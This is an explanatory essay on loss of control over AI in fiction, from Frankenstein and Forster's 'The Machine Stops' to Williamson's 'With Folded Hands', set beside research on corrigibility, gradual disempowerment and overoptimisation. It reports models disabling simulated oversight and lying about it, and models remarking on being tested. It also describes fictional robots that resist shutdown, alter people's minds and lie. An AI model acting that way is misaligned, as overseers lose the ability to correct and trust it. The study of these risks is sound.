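# Loss of control over AI in short stories and novels

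## What losing control of AI means, and the older stories behind it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Writers of fiction have described such situations since at least 1909, when the English novelist E. M. Forster published "The Machine Stops", a story about people who depend on a machine for everything. Isaac Asimov's robot stories and Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* belong to the same tradition, and in recent years people who work on AI risk have added stories of their own. AI researchers, evaluators and safety bodies now describe the danger in technical documents as well. To set the stories beside those documents, a reader needs a few definitions, and some acquaintance with three older works that gave later writers much of their material: Mary Shelley's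 *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*

### Ceding control and undermining it

The definition above follows *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining the measures that restrain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that insults a customer falls well short of that, since its operator can switch it off. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

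*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains how passive loss of control happens. Organisations hand important decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, or because they trust the results. The decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to usefully check them or step in. This can happen without any system resisting anyone. When it happens slowly, researchers call it gradual disempowerment.

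In active loss of control, the system itself gets around its overseers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for this: the system must have the necessary abilities, it must tend to use them against human control, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Deployment matters because a system with permission to run part of an electricity grid can do harm that the same system could not do on an isolated test computer. People may also supply the opportunity on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* points to Conway and Moltbook, projects that show AI agents (programs that plan and act by themselves) working with a high degree of autonomy and earning cryptocurrency to keep themselves running.

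Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised concerns about the active form decades ago. Experts still disagree about how likely it is, and some think human extinction is plausible while others dismiss the idea. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 recent experiments on properties such as deception and self-preservation and found loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade reflects the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the experiments gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use, and the systems they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, well behind the models of late 2026. The review did not cover the slower, passive form.

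Control of an AI can mean several things. Uuk and colleagues borrow a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At one end, a system follows orders literally. Further along, it applies common sense to them or infers what the person giving them probably wants. At the far end, it does what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy argues that both ends are dangerous, because literal obedience produces harmful acts that nobody intended and complete delegation is already a loss of control. Between these ends, giving a system more freedom to interpret orders makes it less likely to carry them out stupidly but harder to predict. Fiction about thinking machines tends towards the two ends, with wish-granting computers at one and guardians that no longer wait for orders at the other.

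In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most of this literature never establishes what control is. They define it from the human side, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook, they point out, still goes hungry. They conclude from this definition that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, a possibility that the usual picture of machine takeover leaves out. One of their examples is a court that receives a flood of AI-generated fake evidence. The judges face more disturbance than they can handle, and the court stops doing what people need it to do, even though no machine has taken it over or tried to.

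The definition is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of this kind have long existed and come in degrees. A flooded court may well recover, so it falls outside the stricter definition, which requires that control can't be regained. Their argument is still useful for reading fiction, because in several of the best-known stories the characters lose the power to choose and achieve their own goals even though the machine never seizes anything.

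### Misalignment, proxies and the off switch

Five technical terms recur in discussions of these stories. *Misalignment* is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its builders or users want. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong lesson from good examples, even though the researchers had asked for the right thing.

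A *proxy objective* is a goal that someone can state or measure and that stands in for everything people care about. In an example from the same publication, researchers used feedback from human evaluators to improve a system's answers, so the evaluators' approval was a proxy for correctness. The system became better at convincing the evaluators that it was right without becoming right more often.

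An *instrumental goal* is something a system seeks because it helps with almost any other goal. If a machine's only task is to keep a greenhouse at twenty degrees, it cannot do that with its power off, so if it can plan, it has a reason to stay switched on. Uuk and colleagues extend the point to acquiring resources and resisting interference. Unlike most fictional rebellions, this behavior involves neither hatred of people nor fear of death.

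*Corrigibility* is the willingness of a system to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. If the greenhouse machine is corrigible, it lets an engineer halt it on a cold night to install new software, even though the temperature will drop. Corrigibility matters most when the builder has got the goal wrong, because a system that resists correction removes the chance to repair the mistake. Uuk and colleagues note that a system stays controllable if it perfectly shares its developers' aims, and that people might still control a misaligned one with enough safety measures.

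*Oversight*, finally, is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. AI systems can make it harder for people to see what they are doing. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Human judgment can also fail without any interference from the AI. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to fix an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. Another study found that three months after AI support arrived in their clinics, doctors had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without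 it.

### Frankenstein, Erewhon and R.U.R.

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the artificial being is a living creature rather than a machine. Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, discovers how to give life to dead matter. He works in secret for nearly two years on a body about eight feet tall, a size he chooses because small parts slow him down. He imagines that "a new species would bless me as its creator and source". When the creature opens its eyes, he runs from the room. When he later finds his apartment empty, he claps his hands for joy and tells no one what he has made.

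People drive the creature away wherever he shows himself. He kills Victor's young brother William, and a court executes an innocent servant, Justine, for the murder. The creature then confronts Victor on a glacier and offers to leave humanity in peace in return for a mate. Victor agrees and begins a second body on a remote Orkney island, but tears it apart while the creature watches through the window. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's friend Clerval and, on the wedding night, his bride Elizabeth. Victor pursues him into the Arctic and dies aboard an explorer's ship. The creature grieves over the corpse, promises to burn himself to death, and disappears across the ice.

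Later writers took from Frankenstein the maker who regrets what he has made, though Shelley's Victor accepts less blame than his reputation suggests. He calls himself the true murderer of William and Justine, "not in deed, but in effect", but on his deathbed he looks back over his conduct and does not "find it blameable". He regrets making the creature, while the creature complains of how he was treated afterwards: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." If the creature is right, the fault lies in his abandonment rather than his design, and Victor might have prevented the harm that followed by staying with him. Because Victor kept the experiment secret, nobody else could object before it succeeded or help him after it went wrong.

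The passage in *Frankenstein* closest to present-day concerns is Victor's decision not to make the creature a mate. He has no idea what her character will be, and he fears she "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". AI developers are in a comparable position because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave after training.

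Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) shifts the danger from a single creature to machinery in general. The book grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper article Butler published in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. The novel's narrator reaches a country that destroyed most of its machines some five hundred years earlier, and he translates the treatise that persuaded people to do it. The treatise applies evolution to machines, arguing that consciousness once arose on a planet that had none, so a new kind could arise again. It adds that needing human help to breed doesn't set machines apart from living things, because red clover needs the bumblebee. Its writer fears how fast machines are improving, which is far faster than animals ever changed, rather than any machine that already exists.

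His best argument is about dependence. He says humanity would die out in six weeks without any machines or any knowledge of how to make them. Anyone who neglects the newest machinery falls behind in competition, so each step makes sense to the person who takes it, while "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". A sudden halt would bring anarchy, because steam power has allowed the population to grow. This is the passive form of losing control. It involves the competitive pressure that Uuk and colleagues describe, and going back would be ruinous.

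The treatise also presents a case for surrendering to the machines. They would need people and so would treat them well, as farmers treat livestock, and most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. The writer finds this dishonourable and demands the destruction of everything invented in the past three hundred years. The Erewhonians settle on 271 years, after a long dispute over a washerwoman's mangle, and a civil war over the machines is said to have halved the population. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. His narrator thinks the Erewhonians are far too easily led by philosophers, and he also reports a rival treatise which holds that machines are merely extra limbs.

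Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, from 1920, added the uprising. Its robots are artificial living beings in human form, which a company mass-produces and sells worldwide as tireless workers. In Standard Ebooks' summary, Helena Glory visits the factory hoping to improve the robots' lot and looks for a way to give them souls. At her request, a company scientist alters some of them, and these robots learn to resent their masters. Meanwhile, humans have stopped working and having children. The robots rise and kill everyone except Alquist, an employee who still works with his hands. Helena has burned the instructions for making robots, so they face extinction too, until Alquist finds two robots in love and sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

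The play's success spread the word "robot" around the world. Čapek thought critics focused too much on the robots and, according to the online guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, protested that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". His human characters mean well. Domin wants to free humanity from labour, Helena wants to free the robots from misery, and the disaster would not happen without both of them. The play differs from the technical account in one respect: its robots become dangerous by becoming more like humans, whereas the greenhouse machine would resist its engineer even without a soul.

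### The "Frankenstein complex"

The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov disliked this plot and called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex", the expectation that an artificial being will turn on its maker. Many of the humans in his robot stories have this fear, and the company that builds the robots has to sell them despite it. "Complex" is a psychological term, which implies that the fear is a symptom to treat rather than an argument to answer. Asimov thought that engineers fit dangerous tools with safeguards, and he built laws into his robots for this purpose.

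The term "Frankenstein complex" is a good criticism of stories in which creation is a sin and rebellion its punishment. It fits Shelley's novel badly, because the creature turns violent only after his maker has deserted him. It is also no answer to Butler, whose machines bear no malice, or to the argument from instrumental goals, in which a machine resists being switched off because it could not then finish its task, so a reader can reject the Frankenstein complex and still have good reasons to worry about whether an AI can be switched off.

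These older works suggest three questions to ask of every later story. The first is what the builder feels, whether that builder is a lone inventor like Victor or a company like Domin's, and whether the feeling comes early enough to change anything. The second is whether oversight fails because the machine evades it, because people gave it up, or because they never set it up. The third is why the machine's rule appeals to those who live under it. The plainest answer to the third is in Butler's treatise, where food and clothing get better and cheaper.

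## Forster's "The Machine Stops": dependence without a takeover

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, notes that E. M. Forster acknowledged Samuel Butler's influence. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) takes place long after humanity has accepted the bargain that Butler's treatise describes. People live underground, one to a room, and a worldwide system called the Machine supplies their food, air, light, medicine and company. It never seizes power, and the people who designed it are long dead. At the end it stops, and almost everyone who depended on it dies.

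The story first appeared in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909. Some references date it to 1928, when Forster reprinted it in his collection *The Eternal Moment and Other Stories*. That date wrongly places the story after *R.U.R.*, which it preceded by eleven years.

### Vashti and Kuno

Vashti lives in a hexagonal room with an armchair and a reading-desk. She has no teeth or hair, and her face is "as white as a fungus". She knows several thousand people, whom she sees and hears through the Machine, and spends her days exchanging "ideas" with them and giving ten-minute lectures on the history of music. Buttons bring her food, a bath or a bed. For anything else she looks up the right button in the Book of the Machine, a manual from the Central Committee that she kisses when she is sure nobody is watching.

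Vashti's son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth. He asks her to visit because he wants to talk to her without the Machine in between, and she reluctantly takes an air-ship. As the passengers board, a man drops his Book on the gangway. The floor of a room lifts a dropped Book automatically, but the gangway does not. The man feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the Book there, and Vashti treads on its pages. During the flight she asks the attendant to cover the window, because the Himalayas give her no ideas.

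Vashti learns that Kuno has been outside without a permit. He paced the railway platform to recover a sense of near and far, then exercised until he was strong enough to climb an old ventilation shaft. At the top he saw the hills of Wessex, and a woman living in air that everyone believes to be deadly. Then the Mending Apparatus, the Machine's self-repair system, closed the leak he had made and sent out long white worms. They dragged him underground, and one of them killed the woman, who had come to help him. The Central Committee now threatens him with Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface. Vashti concludes that he is mad and goes home.

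The worms are the nearest thing in the story to a hostile machine, but they may only be clearing up after a repair, since they also carry off ferns, brushwood and everything else movable in the hollow. The society's rules are crueller. It kills infants at birth if they look likely to grow strong, and the Committee has refused Kuno's request to become a father. Forster's narrator attributes some decisions to the Committee and others to the Machine, and it is hard to separate the two.

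### How the people lose control

In the years after Kuno's escape, the authorities abolish respirators, so nobody can visit the surface. A few lecturers complain that they have lost access to their subject, but they give in when they find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from earlier lectures. One celebrated speaker warns his audience against first-hand ideas and recommends tenth-hand ones. Almost everything people know about the world now reaches them through the Machine. They also begin to worship it openly. In theory it is still their tool, but anyone who refuses a minimum of worship risks Homelessness.

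The Central Committee announces these changes but does not cause them. Forster compares its members to the kings of an earlier age, who did not cause the wars of their time, and says they yield to a pressure whose source nobody knows. The original designers left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion. But the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and in all the world there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". None of the designers remains to regret the Machine, as Victor Frankenstein regretted his creature, or to explain it to the people who run it.

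Then small things go wrong. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to deal with them shortly. When nothing changes, she threatens to go to the Central Committee, but it accepts no personal complaints, and she must complain through the Mending Apparatus committee itself. She asks whether anyone else has complained. The Committee refuses to answer, so she cannot find out whether the fault affects only her.

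Nobody repairs the sighing noise in Vashti's music, and in time she accepts it as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. They compare each new fault with those they have recently put up with, so the Machine can decay a long way without ever seeming much worse than before.

People cannot adapt to going without sleep, however, and when beds fail to appear all over the world, they panic, suspect sabotage and call for the culprit's death. The Committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, which calms everyone. The celebrated lecturer asks his audience to do without beds for now, out of sympathy with an apparatus that has treated them so well. Later, as the air turns foul, the people of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station works, though it is in France. This is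 almost the only attempt in the story to relearn a lost skill.

While Vashti is lecturing, the communication system fails everywhere without warning. The hum she has heard since birth stops, and the silence alone kills thousands. Light and air begin to fail. She stumbles into a tunnel full of dying people and finds Kuno, whom the authorities had moved to a room near hers. He tells her that the Homeless are alive on the surface. She fears that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow, and he answers that humanity has learnt its lesson. An air-ship then crashes through the city and kills them both.

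### Enfeeblement

Researchers call what has happened to these people *enfeeblement*. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) takes the term from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who uses it for the gradual loss of the knowledge people need to maintain their own civilisation, until they become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the process as a loop. Each decision to hand a mental task to an AI system makes sense by itself, but the skill then weakens through lack of use, and the person relies on the system more. People may also lose the ability to notice when the system's advice is wrong.

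Evidence that dependence on AI erodes skill is still modest. The doctors who got worse at detecting tumours once they had AI support are a real example, but their loss is far smaller than that of a civilisation that cannot repair its own air supply. Researchers also measured the doctors' decline, whereas Vashti has no record of how the music used to sound.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* extends the idea from practical skills to the ability to work out what matters and commit to it. This fits Vashti well, who is busy all day and proud of her mind but cannot understand, until they are both dying, why her son would want to see her in person.

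### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that people could lose control without any takeover. It starts with why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. People have some explicit control, for example through voting and what they buy, but these systems have also needed human participation to function. A government that depends on workers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them.

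If AI replaces human labour and thinking, that reason weakens, and so do the explicit controls. Losses in one area then spread to others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and culture affects what people buy and how they vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which would be a passive loss of control by a whole civilisation.

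Kuno comes close to the same argument when he tells his mother that people are only blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". This was hypothetical in 1909, and even in the story the Machine still needs people to tend it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens once the systems people depend on can work without them.

David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, gave examples in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If citizens live on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, many might become something like full-time activists, because pressing the government for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. Others might come to see spending on "legacy" humans as irresponsible when the same resources could run millions of virtual beings who are more sympathetic.

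*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI systems. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, they could still displace people who work without AI. Important work would then drift away from human values even though humans still took part in it.

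Forster's story differs from the scenario Kulveit and colleagues fear because his Machine breaks down. The collapse is terrible, but everyone can see that something is wrong, and the survivors are freed from the Machine. Kulveit and colleagues fear systems that keep working, as Asimov's economic machines do, while people lose their say in what the systems are for. There would be no obvious faults like the beds that fail to appear in Forster's story. The remedy would differ too, because Vashti's neighbours needed engineers who understood the whole Machine, whereas a society full of excellent engineers could still lose its influence if AI did the engineering more cheaply.

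Forster also leaves out competition. A single Machine serves the entire earth, and people surrender to it for comfort. In Butler's treatise, anyone who refuses the newest machinery falls behind, which is closer to the modern argument.

### Would everyone lose power?

The main objection comes from the researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI systems can invest it for them. Most people may well lose influence, but the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and if developers have solved alignment, truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. Davidson guesses that all humans are ten times less likely to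 lose power despite aligned AI than the world is to see either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be very good, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

In a comment, *Also very rough response*, Kulveit answered that the people nominally in charge of an institution are often closer to its servants. Britain's tax authority still collects money in His Majesty's name, though the king now has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, whoever leads it. Davidson asked why the people at the top would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. Another commenter objected to the example because English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

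Forster's Central Committee, which yields to pressures it does not understand, is the kind of body Kulveit has in mind. But the Committee is not evidence for his view, because Forster never explains where the pressure comes from. Davidson's objection seems to weaken the claim that every human would lose power. It does much less to weaken the claim that ordinary people would, which he largely accepts. Someone in Vashti's position would take little comfort in a few Committee members still being in charge.

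Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with powerful AI to help. In "The Machine Stops", people have years of warning and spend them getting used to the faults. By the time they badly want the faults fixed, nobody has the skill to do it, and the apparatus that should help is also broken. Davidson's more hopeful view depends on the AI helpers being reliable, and he makes an exception for severe misalignment.

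Petr Jedlička makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes each risk worse but omit the feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements against AI. This is a reasonable criticism of forecasts, since forecasters have to explain why nobody resists. It applies less to Forster's story than its docile characters suggest. Vashti mentions a Great Rebellion, after which the authorities threw the losers out onto the surface and left their bones around the exits as a lesson. Forster does not explain what the rebels wanted, but some people had fought the system before the rest settled into comfort.

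## Williamson's "With Folded Hands": protection that cannot be refused

In Forster's story, the Machine already runs everything at the start. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" shows an earlier stage, in which the machines come to an ordinary town, offer a free trial and win people over. Williamson, an American writer, published it in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Silverberg (1968) placed it last in the ten-story anthology *Men and Machines*.

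The robots in the story are meant to keep people safe and happy, and they never turn against that purpose or act out of malice. They are a clear case of *benevolent optimisation*, in which a machine pursues a goal that sounds good for people but takes it further than they would accept.

### The free trial

Underhill sells androids, large and clumsy household robots, in the small town of Two Rivers, and he is behind on his loans. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new building on a vacant block, with a small, graceful black machine in its window. The sign reads "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Inside, another of these machines, called humanoids, greets him by name. It offers a free demonstration with no payment down and says it is time to discuss liquidating his business.

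The next day a humanoid in Underhill's office asks him to sign over his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. It expects the free trial to make most people glad to sign. It explains that each unit is only a limb and sense organ of one great brain on the planet Wing IV. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work any more, and the bank refuses Underhill another loan. At home he orders a humanoid out of the house, but his wife Aurora has accepted the trial, and it will leave only if she asks. It has cleaned the house and done her hair, and it is cooking the most elaborate dinner he can remember. When he tries to persuade her to send it away, she starts to cry and he gives in.

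Underhill refuses to sign, but this makes little difference. The bank, now staffed by humanoids, forces him into bankruptcy, and the case takes only a few days because humanoids assist all the judges. A humanoid then bulldozes his shop. As part of the free trial, others rebuild his house with doors that only they can open.

The humanoids stop Aurora cooking, sewing and driving. They remove her novels, which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations, and then her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. Her son Frank loses his football and skates. Her daughter Gay, who wanted to be a great musician, keeps her violin but stops playing it, since she will never be as good as her humanoid teacher. When Aurora asks in tears whether the family can ever get rid of the humanoids, the one beside her answers that humanoids serve all men forever.

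### Sledge's confession

Aurora has rented the rooms over the garage to a sick old man named Sledge, and the humanoids do not enter them. Sledge tells Underhill that he invented the humanoids. Sixty years earlier he taught atomic theory at a small college on Wing IV. A wartime accident killed the woman he had hoped to marry. After that war, his research produced a few pages of mathematics about the forces inside atoms. They looked harmless, and the military authorities cleared them for publication. A year later he realised that the mathematics could be used to make a beam that split heavy atoms at a distance, even those in the silver coins in a man's pocket. Scientists abroad had evidently realised it too. The war that followed lasted less than a year and wiped out most life on the planet.

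Sledge blamed himself, and the guilt destroyed what was left of his faith in people. He began to design machines that would clear the rubble and that nobody could use for war or crime. Politicians and soldiers wanted unrestricted machines to loot other planets, so he fled to a poisoned, empty island and worked there with only robots for company. By then his aim had grown to building machines "able to save men from themselves".

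Sledge was happy on the island until a man with a gun got past the defences and screamed that he had come to set men free. The humanoids overpowered the man and operated on his brain. When Sledge next saw him, the man grinned and whispered that he liked the humanoids. Sledge then toured the planet to find out why anyone would hate him, and found people sitting idle. The humanoids had forbidden science and most active sports, supervised sex, and kept every means of suicide out of reach. Sledge went back to change the directive, but the humanoids stopped him and exiled him.

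### The attack on Wing IV

Sledge has tried three times to return with an armed ship, and the humanoids' patrols turned him back each time. In the garage rooms he is building a device that should turn the hydrogen in Wing IV's seas into helium and blow up the planet, 109 light-years away. Underhill makes parts for the instrument that aims it. When it is ready, Sledge fires the beam while Underhill watches some humanoids at work across the alley to see whether they stop.

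The humanoids carry on working. One of them breaks down the door, disconnects the device and explains what went wrong. They had learned how to shield the brain by studying the equipment of the man who came to shoot Sledge. They had also always known about Sledge's new project, and let him finish it because they wanted it as a source of power. With unlimited energy, they can now serve people on every world of every star.

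Sledge collapses, and the humanoids carry him off. The next day Underhill finds him in hospital, cheerful, with a bandaged head. A humanoid says it removed a tumour that had made Sledge imagine he built the humanoids and disliked their directive. Sledge remarks that "whoever did design them, they're pretty wonderful". Underhill knows that the humanoid is lying and that the surgeons cut out Sledge's memories. On the drive home, the humanoid at the wheel asks Underhill whether he is unhappy. Terrified, he replies that he has just found out he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him. He folds his hands on his knees because there is nothing left for them to do.

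### What Sledge's safeguards kept out

Sledge gave the machines permanent commands so that no government could turn them into weapons. He put their intelligence in one central brain because people could tamper with separate robots. He designed that brain to defend the directive against anyone who tried to alter it, and no human being but him could come near it. All these measures guard against human interference, but none provides for a mistake in the directive itself, and Sledge mentions no off switch and no way to amend the directive.

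Sledge did exempt himself, through an order in the machine's relays that barred the humanoids from interfering with his freedom, entering any place where he was, or touching him unless he asked. However, he was so anxious to protect the directive that he ranked this order below it. His immunity therefore fails whenever he threatens the directive. Otherwise, it keeps the humanoids out of his rooms, and it makes them release him after his last raid, once they have taken his weapons.

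The directive does not tell the humanoids to preserve themselves, but *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) points out that they do so anyway because they could not otherwise serve, obey or guard anyone. Self-preservation is therefore an instrumental goal for them.

Guilt explains much of this design. Unlike Victor Frankenstein, who feels remorse after he has made his creature, Sledge feels it beforehand, and it is his reason for building. People had used his discovery to destroy a world, so he decided that they must have no control over his next invention. He had some grounds for this, because there were soldiers who wanted robots for looting. But a design that stops a warlord from taking control also stops an engineer from correcting a fault, unless somebody is trusted with access. Sledge worked alone and trusted nobody with it, so he gave up corrigibility to gain security against misuse.

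He also failed to look at the results. For years he improved the humanoids and planned how to introduce them with as little opposition as possible, assuming that nearly everyone was grateful. He was the only person who could oversee the machines, and he had neglected to do so long before they kept him from the relays.

Sledge feels regret but is no more careful. He responds to the humanoids with another secret invention that can destroy a planet, and his only colleague is a bankrupt salesman. Like his mathematics, the invention is eventually used for a purpose he never intended.

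### The bomb, the crib and the novel

In a 1991 interview with Larry McCaffrey, Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had begun to haunt science fiction. He had a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might have disastrous results in the long run. The issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* that carried the story opens with an editorial on Teflon, "Too Perfect Plastic", which describes the material's usefulness in handling uranium compounds for the Manhattan Project.

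The plot grew from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand heat, gravity and radiation that he could not. Williamson extended the idea in his notes, concluding that a perfect machine would be perfectly destructive.

Williamson connected the story with his childhood only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico, which terrified his mother. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it too long, when he needed to crawl. He felt trapped by people he could not hate because he loved them. This may be why the humanoids, with their soft voices and plastic building blocks, resemble anxious parents. Sledge's guilt fits the earlier account about the bomb, while life in Underhill's house fits the one about the crib.

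John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, wanted a sequel, so Williamson wrote a serial that became the novel *The Humanoids* (1949), in which the inventor is named Mansfield. Clay Forester, a government physicist in charge of a secret weapon, joins a band of rebels with psychic powers after the humanoids reach his planet and drug his unhappy wife. He tries to reach Wing IV and change the directive, but he fails and meets Mansfield, who explains the humanoids' purpose and defends them. The machines alter Forester's mind against his will. He wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist, and learns that a fellow rebel is choosing planets in the Andromeda galaxy for people and humanoids to settle.

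In the novelette, the builder repents, and the reader knows that surgery caused his final contentment. The builder in the novel is content without surgery, and the hero comes to agree with him. Kirkus Reviews found *The Humanoids* more hopeful than the "chilling" original. Williamson told McCaffrey that he had meant the ending as a tragedy, seen through the eyes of people the machines had brainwashed into thinking they were happy, but that no two newspaper reviewers read it the same way. In 1983 he told Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, that the novelette had "said the same thing more effectively".

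The reviewers' confusion is understandable. Once a machine can change the minds of the people who judge it, their approval is no longer evidence that it has treated them well. This is harder to notice in the novel than in the novelette, because the novel ends with Forester's own altered judgement.

Williamson's friend and fellow science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl reported in 1978 that Marvin Minsky, founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had called the novel the best nontechnical description yet of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate.

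### Why early success wins consent

A small calculation shows how a machine can first help people and then ruin their lives without changing its goal. Suppose a town has 10 units of resources to divide between safety, *s*, and freedom, *f*. The value of people's lives is the square root of *s* times *f*, so if either falls to zero, so does the value. The machine's proxy objective is safety alone, so it tries to maximize *s* and ignores *f*.

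| Stage | Safety *s* | Freedom *f* | Value √(*s* × *f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine arrives | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| After it uses the spare resources | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After it starts to take freedom | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| When it has finished | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the town uses only 7 of its 10 units of resources. If the machine takes the easiest gains first, it turns the 3 spare units into safety without reducing anyone's freedom. The town is then as well off as it can be. But the machine has no reason to stop there, since it can still increase safety by taking resources from freedom.

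People have good reason to welcome the first step, in which they gain safety and lose nothing. They may go on defending the machine after that, because at *s* = 8 and *f* = 2 they are past their best point but still better off than before it came. Value drops below its starting level only when safety reaches about 8.9. Over the first 3 units of safety beyond the best point, value falls by 1 unit, and over the last 2 it falls by the remaining 4. Anyone who waits until life is plainly worse than it used to be will have very little freedom left and will have lost the power to refuse. Aurora could have sent the humanoid away on the first evening, when she was delighted with it, but she no longer can by the time she loathes it.

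*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, people care about several features of the world, a robot's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them all. If the robot's work settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly and spending the freed resources on a feature its objective includes, so the state would not be final. The humanoids follow the same logic when they take Aurora's sweets.

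Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. If the town had a law that the machine could not change, and it kept freedom at 4 or above, the machine would stop at *s* = 6 and *f* = 4. The value would be 4.9, almost the best possible.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which maximising an incomplete objective must eventually cause unlimited harm. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and a feature left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Their example is a content recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but tell the system to maximise only the first two. Overall value rises at first, levels off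 and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two of the four they choose.

Adding freedom to the directive would work in the example, where people care about only two things, but real designers cannot list everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider other remedies. One is to make the robot leave the omitted features as they are. In the example, it would have to keep freedom at 5, so it would stop at *s* = 5, which happens to be the best point. This would be harder for a real robot, which would have to avoid disturbing a large and unknown set of things.

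Another remedy is to check the results at regular intervals, then change the objective or switch the robot off. This helps people if the robot wastes nothing it takes, changes the world slowly enough for them to react, and does not stop them from adjusting its goal. Sledge designed his machine to break the last condition. The theorems about overoptimisation apply to an objective that nobody revises, so they are a strong criticism of his directive but a weaker one of developers who can still correct their systems.

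### Perfection and clumsiness

Underhill complains that the humanoids are too perfect, and Sledge admits that he was altogether too successful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this complaint. It studies agents whose fixed objective scores outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that acts at random is safe because causing a catastrophe takes great competence, but a sufficiently capable agent with the same objective tends to cause one.

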